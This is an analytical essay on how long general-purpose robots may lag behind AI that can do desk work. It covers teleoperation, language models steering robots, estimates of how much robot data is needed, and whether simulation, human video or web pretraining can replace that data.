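Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but they aren't very useful. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' brains, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, because their hands fall short of human hands and their parts wear out. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in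 its elbow has worn down isn't worth buying, however clever it is.

Cotra and Lee were discussing when AI could keep itself going, and keep growing, if every human died. That would require robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories, so it is a much later milestone than AGI. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median is fifty. Yet according to Cotra, Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if the necessary cognitive abilities arrived within ten years. Both can imagine intelligence arriving before adequate bodies, and much of their disagreement is about how much later the bodies will come.

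Teleoperation can test this, because it puts a human brain in control of a present-day robot. Plenty of people would steer robots for a dollar an hour, but hardly anyone pays them to do ordinary jobs this way. If robots lacked only brains, this would be a good business. Binder himself calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Adding an operator at a dollar an hour would lengthen that by only a day or two. Since few companies use teleoperated robots this way, a present-day robot with a person at the controls probably can't replace a worker.

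Binder replies that remote control has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, such as on the seabed. That makes sense if the operator earns as much as the worker would, but companies could hire cheaper operators abroad, and his reply doesn't explain why they don't. His better reply is that teleoperation is clumsy, so it shows only the minimum that a robot's body can do. The operator works through a headset or hand controls, often with a delay and without feeling what the gripper touches, whereas an AI could read the robot's sensors and command its joints directly. Even with these handicaps, a remote operator got 1X's home robot to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry.

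The reply rebuts the claim that today's bodies are useless, but only partly rebuts the claim that they aren't good enough. A poor connection may explain why operators are slow, and an AI would avoid some of that, but the elbow motor would still wear out. Lee allows that quality and quantity can substitute for each other. He says cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, though people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

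### Language models at the controls

Researchers have begun to test whether models built mainly for other purposes can steer robots. In late 2025, *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. At each step, the model received a new still image, all the earlier images and its own notes. It could then command the robot to drive forward or reverse for a number of seconds, or to turn by a number of degrees. Its task was to find and touch a toy penguin.

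The model succeeded in four of five trials. In the other, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it could not feel. In one run, the penguin was slightly to the left and disappeared from view as the robot drove forward. The model inferred that the penguin must now be further left and turned towards it. Later it lost the penguin again and went after a different one across the room. When the task was to knock the penguin over, the model backed up after hitting it, saw that it was still standing and hit it again. It completed that task in two of five trials and failed to find the penguin in another two.

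Spinelli and Martins argue that these results challenge the view that this kind of physical understanding requires a body. The results do count against a narrow version of that view, that a system can't keep track of objects in a room unless it has learned by moving around in one. But there were few trials, and four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 99%. Also, the robot's own electronics handled the motors, and the robot waited while the model computed.

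The models did worse with more demanding controls. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models chose each movement of the gripper, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when they supervised a separate network already trained to move the arm. No model could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor by controlling its joints. The models were also too slow to control a robot in real time. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models generated their commands.

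Progress since then has been quick. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify the positions a gripper should move to without a specialised model underneath. An OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and its fifth attempt was very good. Roboticists quoted in Williams's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) were startled, but pointed out that it stops for seconds at a time to think and is too large to run on board a robot. On real two-armed robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts at 16 tasks. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in the same test.

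The broadest test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor belt.

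But the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no laundry attempt ended with an item in the washing machine. The models did best when the main difficulty was working out what to do, and badly when they had to handle awkward or floppy objects. The tasks they did badly resemble those Binder lists as taking longest to automate, although he expects that an AGI could manage laundry. A simulation also can't show whether a robot would last a year in a laundry room.

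Some robotics work is remote work, which may help explain why language models have improved at it so quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't work out how to connect to a robot dog without help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did the tasks that human teams had completed with the same kind of robot, on its own and about 20 times faster than the fastest team. Much of the work was finding the right software and writing code for it, which language models are good at.

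### Why the strong thesis survives

Binder argues that if an AI can do all remote work, it can learn to run robots. The strong thesis holds that no AI will be able to do all remote work unless it has learned through a body. Both can be true, because developers might spend years giving a system bodily experience before it can do all remote work and easily learn to operate new robots. The need for that experience would then have delayed AGI, even though Binder was right.

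Binder's argument gives supporters of the strong thesis some help, because he says that remote work requires spatial reasoning and physical prediction. If only a body can teach those skills, a model without one will fail at some remote jobs. An animator, for example, has to know how a heavy suitcase swings. Binder could answer that models are already learning such skills from text, images and simulation, and the robot tests support him. Any case against the strong thesis has to rest on that kind of evidence, because Binder assumes the existence of the AI that the thesis says can't exist.

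The evidence so far is suggestive but incomplete. No present model can do all remote work, so none can be a counterexample to the thesis. Binder's argument also implies that an AI that can't learn to run a good enough robot can't do all remote work. If the laundry failures come from the models rather than from the simulated hands, the same weakness should show up in some desk jobs.

### How long the robots would lag

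Binder's argument is stronger against the definitional thesis, which allows any kind of training. If he is right, most of the remaining delay is the time it takes to produce suitable bodies.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI masters desk work in 2032. If AGI only has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, one robot with a simple gripper might be enough, and the delay could be a few months, or zero if a robot had already passed the test. If AGI has to do nearly all valuable work at human cost, the delay depends on when cheap bodies that last for years become available. Binder expects an AGI to improve the designs during a build-out that would take several years anyway. Lee thinks getting from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to at least 100 million cost-effective robots would take ten to twenty years. If the prototype came in 2034, those robots would exist sometime between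 2044 and 2054.

Some definitions of AGI assume that the lag is short. One discussed on the blog Second Thoughts relies on the claim that capable robots will follow "within a few years at most" once AI can do most knowledge work. When a reader asked how plausible that was, the author called it an intuition, based partly on how quickly robot software was improving.

AI could transform physical work during the lag by directing people. Forethought expects this to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, before robot factories and, eventually, machines built on an atomic scale. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone while an AI watched and gave advice. AI could also plan the work of whole factories, and people who had lost desk jobs could move into manual ones. Forethought roughly estimates that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it and the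 extra workers would double it again, bringing output to about ten times today's level. This may count some gains twice, since the best firms are probably productive partly because they employ the best workers.

Even Lee thinks that, if people were willing, AI could direct a whole society through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people can do at a reasonable cost. On the definitional thesis, such an AI still wouldn't be an AGI, because people would do the physical work. For example, it might talk an inexperienced electrician through rewiring a house, but the electrician would do the rewiring.

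## How much robot data is needed, and how fast it can be gathered

The best-known estimate of how much data robots lack comes from the Berkeley roboticist Goldberg (2025). In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, he argued that large AI models have had about 100,000 years' worth of data, while robots have had about one year's worth. He was asking when general-purpose robots would arrive, not when AGI would, so his figure is relevant to AGI only if AGI has to learn from data recorded by robots, as the strong thesis suggests, or if the definition of AGI includes physical work.

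### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots instead need video paired with the commands that moved the robot. The largest such dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data, which many robots and operators had recorded in under a year. At a rate of one year of data per year, robots would take about 100,000 years to catch up.

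A rough check supports the first figure. Potter says the biggest AI models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 103,000 years to read 18 trillion tokens. But GPT-3 could already write fluent prose, and its 300 billion training tokens would take only about 1,700 years to read. The gap therefore depends heavily on which model robots have to match.

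Goldberg doesn't expect general-purpose robots to take 100,000 years, and hopes to see them in his lifetime. We could treat his calculation as a forecast only if we assumed that robots need as much data as language models, that people will keep collecting it at the 2025 rate, and that every hour of data is equally useful.

The amounts need not be equal, because the sum converts text into time using human reading speed, which doesn't measure how much a network learns from a page. Robots might need more data than language models did. *Robot butlers on the horizon*, a summary from CITRIS, a research centre to which Goldberg belongs, says researchers expect complex physical tasks to need much more. Robots might also need less. 董's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年* reports that in July 2026 Yao Maoqing, a senior executive at AgiBot, put the requirement at around 100 million hours. By his estimate, that would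 be enough for a robot to follow open-ended instructions straight out of the box and succeed at 70% to 80% of attempts at common tasks.

A robot-year is the data one robot produces by recording continuously for a year, or about 8,766 hours. Yao's figure is therefore about 11,400 robot-years, a ninth of Goldberg's. Yao runs a company that sells data for training robots, and his figure covers embodied data in general, which can include recordings of people.

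The constant rate is the least realistic of the three assumptions. Potter describes data-collection factories staffed by people who steer robots through tasks full-time. A factory with 100 robots, each recording eight hours a day, would log a robot-year in eleven days.

Some hours of robot data are also more useful than others. Goldberg counts Waymo's taxis as robots that gather data as they work. If 4,000 of them each recorded useful data a quarter of the time, they would add 1,000 robot-years of data every year, but no one would expect a model to learn to fold towels from driving data.

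### The same sum with a fleet

Suppose 10,000 robots each yield usable data a quarter of the time. Together they record 2,500 robot-years a year, so a fleet that never grows needs 40 years to reach 100,000. For a growing fleet, let N be the number of robots at the start, u the share of the time that yields usable data, and d the number of years the fleet takes to double. After T years it has recorded

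N · u · (d / ln 2) · (2^(T/d) − 1)

robot-years. If R is the number required, the wait is

T = d · log₂(1 + R · ln 2 / (N · u · d))

The table gives the wait in years for three requirements. The fleet size, usable share and doubling times are invented.

| Robot-years required | Fleet stays at 10,000 | Fleet doubles every three years | Fleet doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,400 (Yao's 100 million hours) | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
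| 100,000 (Goldberg's figure) | 40 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 20 | 8.1 |

Underestimating how much data is needed adds far less delay if the fleet keeps doubling than if it stays the same size, but the fleet has to become very large. By the time it has recorded 100,000 robot-years of data, it has about 102,000 robots in the slower case and 287,000 in the faster one.

A starting fleet of 10,000 is plausible, since a local official told the forum where Yao spoke that AgiBot alone had built 15,000 robots by the end of June 2026. But manufacturers may not be able to keep doubling output, and a working robot may not be recording anything. Goldberg says that industry has thousands of robots working around the clock but saves little of their data. If the usable share were one-fortieth instead of a quarter, the effect would be the same as needing ten times as much data.

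Yao expects robots to have their "ChatGPT moment" in two years, depending mainly on data. To record 100 million hours in that time with robots alone, companies would need an average of about 23,000 robots producing usable data a quarter of the time. The forum's other speakers gave estimates of up to five years. One of them, from Physical Intelligence, said that before he joined the company, he would have guessed ten years.

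### What robots have recorded so far

The largest datasets in robotics don't come mainly from robots. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings of people or robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, with 10,000 more hours added each week. Generalist mentioned both recording devices and robots, and said that data no longer limited robotics. In April 2026, it clarified that the base models of GEN-0 and its successor, GEN-1, had trained on no robot data. The data came from people wearing cheap devices that recorded what they did. By then the company had half a million hours of it.

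Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours of data from handheld devices that need no robot, and 7,200 hours from robots that tidied sofas, sorted shoe cabinets and put away kitchenware in real homes. Dyna Robotics, an American company, had more than 200,000 hours in July 2026, according to 董, but that total includes both video of people and robot recordings. A month later, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on over a million hours of human video.

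| Dataset | Hours | Robot-years, or the equivalent | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambi Robotics, four years to 2025 | About 193,000 | 22 | Robots sorting parcels for customers |
| Largest teleoperated dataset known to Goldberg, August 2025 | About 8,800 | 1 | Robots steered by people |
| Xiaomi's home recordings, July 2026 | 7,200 | 0.8 | Robots in real homes |
| Training data for Meta's RoboJEPA, 2026 | 6,692 | 0.8 | Robots |
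| Dyna Robotics, July 2026 | 200,000 | 23 | Mixed |
| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | Devices worn by people |
| Xiaomi's handheld recordings, July 2026 | 100,000 | 11 | Handheld devices |

Goldberg's essay gives one year as the size of the largest dataset, then a page or so later mentions 22 robot-years from Ambi, a company he co-founded. The one-year figure refers to the largest dataset collected by teleoperation, whereas Ambi's robots work by themselves and ask people for help when they drop something. Using Ambi's average of 5.5 robot-years a year cuts the estimated time to close the gap from 100,000 years to about 18,000.

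Ambi's data is also much less varied than its size suggests. Its machines sorted over 100 million parcels in those 22 robot-years, or about one every seven seconds. The parcels differ, but the task and the surroundings hardly change. None of the other robot-only datasets in the table is much bigger than one robot-year.

Physical Intelligence probably has a large collection of robot data, though its size is hard to judge from outside. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe training the company's model on data from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes, along with human video and web data. For one test they recruited ten operators from the most experienced 2%, so there must be at least 500 operators in all. The ten had averaged 375 hours each at the controls, or just over 0.4 robot-years in total.

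*Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure, the humanoid maker, has committed a billion dollars to physical AI and achieved a sixfold rise in its robots' success at chores. Neither number shows how many hours its robots have recorded. The table omits Figure, Tesla and China's collection centres because we lack a comparable count for them.

### What an hour costs

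Hardware is no longer the main expense in collecting data with simple robots. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and teleoperation controls that cost less than €5,000, excluding tax and computing. A tabletop system Plappert used at OpenAI around 2020 cost roughly ten times as much. If the new setup recorded usable data a quarter of the time for three years, the equipment would cost about €0.76 per hour of data. A humanoid would cost more, but with either robot, the operator would cost more than the equipment.

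Goldberg has complained that eight hours of this tedious work yields only eight more hours of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). At that rate, 100,000 robot-years of data would take 877 million hours of work, or about 440,000 people working full time for a year. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, their pay would total nearly $9 billion. The largest technology companies could afford that, so closing the gap by hand isn't impossible. But that figure excludes robots, supervisors and repairs, and if only a quarter of the recordings were usable, wages alone would come to about $35 billion.

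### How performance changes as the data grows

*SuperSuit* (2026) followed a single task as the number of teleoperated demonstrations grew. The task was stacking crates, and the researchers gave each trained model 20 attempts:

| Demonstrations | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 |
| 110 | 8 |
| 210 | 12 |
| 410 | 15 |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from 110 to 410 cut failures from 12 to 5 in 20 attempts. The first 50 extra demonstrations brought four more successes, but the last 200 brought only three. Recording all 410 would take about 31 hours. If each doubling of the data kept cutting failures by the same proportion, reaching one failure in a hundred attempts would take about 50,000 demonstrations and nearly 4,000 hours for this one task. Twenty attempts per model is too few to trust such a long extrapolation, but it shows how much more recording the last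 few percentage points of reliability could require.

Larger studies often find a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion. *GEN-0* writes it as

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error in predicting the next action after training on a task, D is the amount of earlier, general training data, and D_c and α are constants for that task. Generalist found the pattern across 16 sets of tasks and saw real robots succeed more often too, although, as we now know, its general training data came from people.

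*Mind to Hand* (2025) reports a similar power law for robot recordings. A curve fitted to the results closely predicted the model's error on recordings it wasn't trained on. That error measures how well the model predicts recorded actions, not how often a robot finishes a job. We also can't work out how much data robots need just from knowing that there is a power law, because the amount depends heavily on the exponent α. Halving the error would take four times as much data if α were 0.5, but about a thousand times as much if it were 0.1.

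Precise work may follow a harsher rule. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) trained controllers to insert a peg, stack blocks and roll a ball, and varied how exact the result had to be. Failures again fell as a power law. But the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a given success rate followed

log N = a + b / (P − c)

where P is the permitted error, a and b are constants, and c is a limit that depends on the system. As P gets close to c, the data needed goes towards infinity. Suppose a robot is working at some distance from its limit, and halving that distance takes ten times as much data. Halving it again then takes another hundred times as much, and halving it a third time takes another ten thousand. The limit was the same for every success rate the researchers tried, so past that point a better robot or sensor would help and more recordings wouldn't. Programs supplied the demonstrations,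 and people steering real robots would probably give messier results.

Generalist's results with GEN-1 suggest that a general robot may not need the enormous amount of data these findings seem to imply. With about an hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 reached an average success rate of 99% at simple jobs such as folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same jobs, and models without the general training averaged 19%. At the Shanghai forum, Dyna's chief scientist likewise said that one or two hours of data were enough for jobs such as slicing celery and stacking cups.

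If each task needed one hour of robot data, a robot could learn 20,000 tasks (an invented number) from 2.3 robot-years. Generalist's GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, may need even less. According to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, it can watch a person use a pair of simple grippers for 3 to 12 seconds, then attempt the same task with the objects in new positions, without changing its parameters. Generalist compares the demonstration to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do.

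So the amount of *robot* data needed could be anywhere from a few robot-years to Goldberg's 100,000 or more, depending on how much a model can learn from other sources. For now, the low figure is plausible only for simple tasks. Generalist says that some tasks it has tried don't reach 99% reliability, and that others would need even higher reliability to be useful. On a strict reading of the strong thesis, the low figure wouldn't help at all, because nearly everything GEN-1 learned about handling objects came from human bodies.

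### Whether variety matters more than hours

Earlier experiments found that robots learn more from new places and objects than from extra demonstrations with the same ones. Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested this at a much larger scale. They trained one model without the fifth of their data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a randomly chosen fifth. Both models had the same amount of data, but the second did significantly better on short tasks that nobody had deliberately recorded.

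They also graded recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts with robots, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them. With ordinary training, adding the poorer recordings could make the model worse. When the researchers labelled each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, performance kept improving as they added more, even though the average quality fell. The labels let the model learn from clumsy folds without copying them.

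The value of an hour of robot data also depends on how many robots can use it. Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry folding on small, light arms and none on a larger pair of industrial arms, but its model folded shirts with the industrial arms in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, succeeded in 80.6%. If this works for other tasks, companies can record data on cheap arms and use it on expensive ones, and data from different companies' fleets could in principle be combined. So far, the model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has been trained on, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

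Generalist also concludes that quality and variety matter more than volume, but its published numbers only weakly support this. It compared eight sets of training data from three suppliers. For one supplier, training on recordings of people doing whatever they liked reduced prediction error by less than 1% compared with training on recordings of set tasks. The error on dexterous tasks differed by about 5% between the best and worst sets. The comparison omits how many hours each set contained, so it can't show whether variety matters more than volume.

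Andrei Danescu, who co-founded the warehouse-robot company Dexory, takes the opposite view. He told Lichtenberg that the useful data is repetitive and boring, because only someone who records the same place in the same way every day can learn how it changes. His company sells this kind of data. He is probably right about tracking warehouse stock, but a robot that has to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen needs variety.

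A fleet could record 100,000 robot-years on schedule and still lack the data a general robot needs. For example, AgiBot's robots recently completed nearly 65,000 operations in six days on an electronics production line, with a 99.99% success rate, but such repetitive work produces little new data.

### Goldberg's way to close the gap

Goldberg proposes getting robots into paid work sooner by combining learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. This means building a robot's software from separate parts that engineers understand. One part might calculate the joint angles that bring a gripper to a chosen point, and another might plan a path there that avoids hitting anything. Engineers can test, correct or replace each part without retraining the rest, which they can't do with a single model that learns to turn camera images directly into movements.

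He thinks the combination can make a robot reliable enough for one narrow job before anyone has enough data for a general one. The robot's work then produces data that improves it and helps it learn a related skill. Ambi's machines went from sorting parcels to stacking them, and Waymo's taxis learned to merge on highways. In both cases, people help remotely when a robot has trouble. Customers pay for the work, so the company doesn't need an hour of an operator's time for each hour of data.

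Computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general learning methods eventually beat systems built on human expertise. Goldberg agrees and expects learned models to surpass the engineered parts in the end. He recommends his approach only as the safest option for the next few years, partly because he doubts that the public and investors will wait much longer. Other roboticists are divided over whether to focus on collecting more data or on engineering, and The Robot Report describes the debate as heated.

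The plan's weakness is its slow start. If a fleet began at Ambi's average of 5.5 robot-years of data a year and doubled that rate every year, it would reach a total of 100,000 robot-years in about 14 years. If the rate doubled every three years, it would take about 36. The data would be much less useful if most of the robots were still handling parcels.

Since Goldberg wrote, learned models have also become better at the job he wanted engineering to do. GEN-1's 99% success rates suggest that a model with broad training can be reliable enough for some paid work after an hour of practice. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes a model that can operate unfamiliar two-armed robots without any recordings from them. The company hopes that this ability, together with pairs of arms costing as little as $2,000, will make new robots useful before they have any data of their own. If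 it works, companies could start with many different jobs and gather more varied data than they would with a fleet that had to begin with parcels.

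## Whether simulation, video and language models can replace robot data

Robots could be ready sooner if training them took less data from real robots. Developers have three main substitutes: simulated robots, video of people working, and models already trained on text and images from the internet. Each supplies part of what a robot has to learn, but all three are weak on what happens when a hand touches something.

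### Why walking transfers and handling objects often doesn't

A physics simulator calculates how a robot's parts would move in response to its motors, gravity and whatever they touch. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which thousands of simulated four-legged robots, practising in parallel, learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. The controller they learned also worked on a real robot.

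No simulator matches reality exactly, so developers vary it on purpose. In domain randomisation, each practice run has slightly different friction, weights and motor delays. Training looks for the controller settings θ that give the highest average score:

E_{ξ∼p} [ R(π_θ, ξ) ]

Here ξ is one set of physical conditions, p is the range they come from, and R is the score that the controller π_θ earns in them. If the range is wide enough, the real world is just one more variation. Varying the conditions isn't always enough. In a 2018 experiment, a four-legged robot's simulated training worked in the real world only after researchers also made the simulated motors more realistic. Some newer controllers use the robot's latest movements to identify the kind of ground it is on, and adjust within a fraction of a second. A humanoid called Digit walked outdoors with a controller of this kind, trained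 only in simulation.

Walking leaves room for error. The ground is usually hard, only the feet touch it, and a robot that puts a foot down a centimetre off can correct itself on the next step. But Goldberg points out that a robot carrying a glass of water can drop it because of an error of less than a millimetre. The robot's grip depends on contacts that keep shifting, slight changes in the shape of the materials, and friction from surface details too small to see.

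Simulators leave much of this out to save computation. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), they mostly treat objects as rigid, simplify their surfaces, and neglect how soft materials deform or how friction varies. Ye and colleagues warn that the resulting movements can look plausible but be physically wrong.

Randomisation is also harder to use here. A robot that handles objects by sight has to cope with variations in both appearance and physics, and *TDC* (2026) describes the combination as intractable. Most object-handling controllers trained in simulation therefore receive exact object positions instead of camera images. Measuring those positions takes laboratory equipment that an ordinary kitchen doesn't have.

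The gap is widest for soft objects. In a 2018 experiment that He and Xu describe, a robot trained in simulation succeeded about 90% of the time at its easiest cloth task, but only 40% of the time at folding a cloth diagonally and 47% at hanging one up.

For rigid objects, simulation can already replace most real practice. One grasping system from 2019 picked up real objects in 70% of attempts after training only in simulation. After 5,000 real grasps it reached 91%, about the same as a system trained on 580,000. A more recent method builds realistic images of a real scene into the simulator. Controllers trained this way averaged 86% success on real robots, compared with 97.5% for controllers trained on real data.

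### A football robot with 140 years of practice

Skild AI has used simulated practice to teach a humanoid robot to play football. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) relays the company's account of the training. The model, S1, first practised dribbling and kicking, with a separate score for each drill and human movements as a reference. It then played matches in which only goals counted, against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did.

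The model accumulated more than 140 years of simulated play, over six times as much experience as Ambi's parcel sorters recorded in four years. It learned to shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall, although nobody rewarded those skills separately. In games with four players, it began to pass the ball. Skild says the model can also play on a real robot against people and other robots.

The company hasn't yet explained how it moved the skill from the simulator to the robot, or how long the training took. Football is also weak evidence about how well robots can use their hands, because a foot touches the ball only briefly and a player can run after a bad touch. Even so, *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the simulated ball's physics needed repeated adjustment to match a real ball's.

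### Simulators that generate video

Nobody has good equations for how every towel and cable moves, but there is plenty of video of both. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on video to predict what a camera would see after a given action. In principle, a robot could practise inside it, as robots do in physics simulators. Developers can also use it to make new recordings. One network generates a video of a robot doing a task, and another estimates the movements that would have produced it. Errors from either network end up in the robot's training data.

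Generated video can already help a robot choose its next movement. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can choose a movement directly from the current image or first generate a short video of what should happen. In familiar simulated scenes, it succeeded 73% of the time without the video and 82% with it. An earlier model from Meta predicts summaries of scenes rather than pixels, as LeCun recommends. After training on over a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot activity, it could plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

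These models predict only a short way ahead. For a robot to practice for years in a generated world, that world would have to stay correct over long stretches, including when the robot does something unusual. If the model sometimes let a cup pass through a tabletop, the robot might learn to put cups away by pushing them through tables. According to He and Xu, checking these models against real physics is still an open problem.

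### How film of people becomes robot data

Film from a head-worn camera shows what a person saw and did, but a robot needs to know how the hands moved. The usual conversion has four steps:

1. Software works out how the camera moved, so that a turn of the head doesn't look like a movement of the hands.
2. It estimates the position of points on each hand in three dimensions.
3. It converts these points into quantities a robot can use, such as the position and angle of the wrist.
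4. People or language models describe what is happening in each clip.

Ma and colleagues describe each hand at each moment with eight numbers. Three give the wrist's position, four its orientation and one how open the hand is. They calculate the last from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

The result runs from 0 for a closed hand to 1 for an open one. That suits a gripper with two fingers, but it leaves out nearly everything the other three fingers do. Someone pinching a coin and someone threading a needle would have almost the same value of g. The researchers removed clips in which the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped around or nothing much happened. This cut about 104,000 hours of film to 50,000, or 5.7 years.

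Exact finger movements are hard to recover from video because the image is flat and a held object often hides the fingers. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve this in the foreseeable future. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence didn't try to estimate how open a person's hand was, so their robots learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

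More film doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human film from about 18 hours to 1,850. On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicting where the wrist would go fell by about a fifth, but the errors for the wrist's rotation and for the fingers did not consistently improve. The researchers suspect this is because human hands differ too much from robot hands and the estimates of finger position are too poor. They used far less film than Ma and colleagues, though, so more might still help.

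### What 50,000 hours of film achieved

Ma and colleagues trained a model on their 50,000 hours, then gave it 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tasks. It succeeded 92% of the time in the scenes where the demonstrations took place, and 69% of the time when the researchers changed the backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height.

The 92% is weak evidence of the film's value, because an early version of the model did almost as well in familiar scenes without film. The table compares models that learned from human film with models that didn't. The simulated results are for that early version.

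| Test | Success without film | Success with film |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar scenes | 87.9% | 87.4–89.0% |
| Simulation, changed scenes | 7.7% | 42.9% |
| Real robot, familiar scenes | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Real robot, different tablecloth or lighting | 2.5% | 67.5% |
| Real robot, 20 tasks with no demonstrations | 20.0% | 30.5% |

The film helped most when the tablecloth or lighting had changed. Without it, the robot succeeded in only one of 40 attempts under those conditions at jobs such as folding a towel. The last row comes from a larger model that had also trained on 14,618 hours of robot recordings and received a picture of the desired result. Film raised its average success rate, but while stacking blocks improved from 0% to 30%, lifting a single block fell from 80% to 30%. Some of this is probably chance, because each task had only ten attempts. The model never managed to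 plug in a cable, with or without film.

Adding film alone would improve results slowly. In the changed simulated scenes, each tenfold increase beyond 100 hours added about eight percentage points. At that rate, getting from 43% to 90% would take nearly a million times as much film, or about five million years of it. Better methods helped much more. The finished model, with wrist cameras and longer training on the robot demonstrations, reached 69% from the same 50,000 hours of film. The larger model, which had both film and robot recordings, reached 85%.

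Hour for hour, film from cameras worn by people can be better than robot data as a starting point for training. A model trained first on 1,000 hours of film succeeded in 25.9% of attempts in changed scenes, compared with 22.4% for one trained first on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. This is probably because people go to more places and do more things than robots do. Both models still needed robot demonstrations afterwards.

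Kareer and colleagues found that a model may need to train on robot data before it can learn from video of people. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks, including sorting eggs by colour. Without the video, robots that had only ever packed eggs sorted them with 57% accuracy, little better than chance. Adding the video raised this to 78%. But models that had first trained on little or no robot data gained nothing from it. This isn't a general rule, since Ma and colleagues trained on video first and it still helped, though they used over 3,000 times as much.

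### What a robot inherits from the internet

A robot model that starts from a network trained on web text and images can tell a mug from a bowl and match the word "mug" to the right object, so developers don't have to teach it these things. In 2023 Google's RT-2 handled objects and symbols that were not in its robot data. He and Xu find that recognising objects, understanding instructions and breaking a job into steps carry over best. The physics of movement, contact and fine control carry over worst, and the web has no record of forces.

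Comparisons between pretraining and training from scratch have given mixed results. In one early study, starting from a pretrained vision network raised success by over 20% across twelve simulated tasks. Other researchers then tuned a network trained from scratch, and it matched or beat the pretrained ones on most tests. He and Xu conclude that pretraining doesn't necessarily beat a well-tuned alternative. But the experiments they cite date from 2023 and tested vision networks, not the much larger models that now control robots. GPT-6.2 Astra's 41% success rate on real two-armed robots suggests that today's general models gain much more from pretraining.

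Robot training can also erase knowledge a model inherited from earlier training. In 2025, researchers found that a model could no longer describe the scene in front of it after learning to act. Another team that year prevented the action training from altering the inherited network and kept training that network on pictures and text. The robot learned faster and handled new situations better, so the inherited knowledge evidently helped.

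### Levine's case for real robots

In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that these substitutes, which he calls surrogate data, can supplement real robot experience but can't replace it. He compares them to a spork, which is a poor replacement for either a spoon or a fork.

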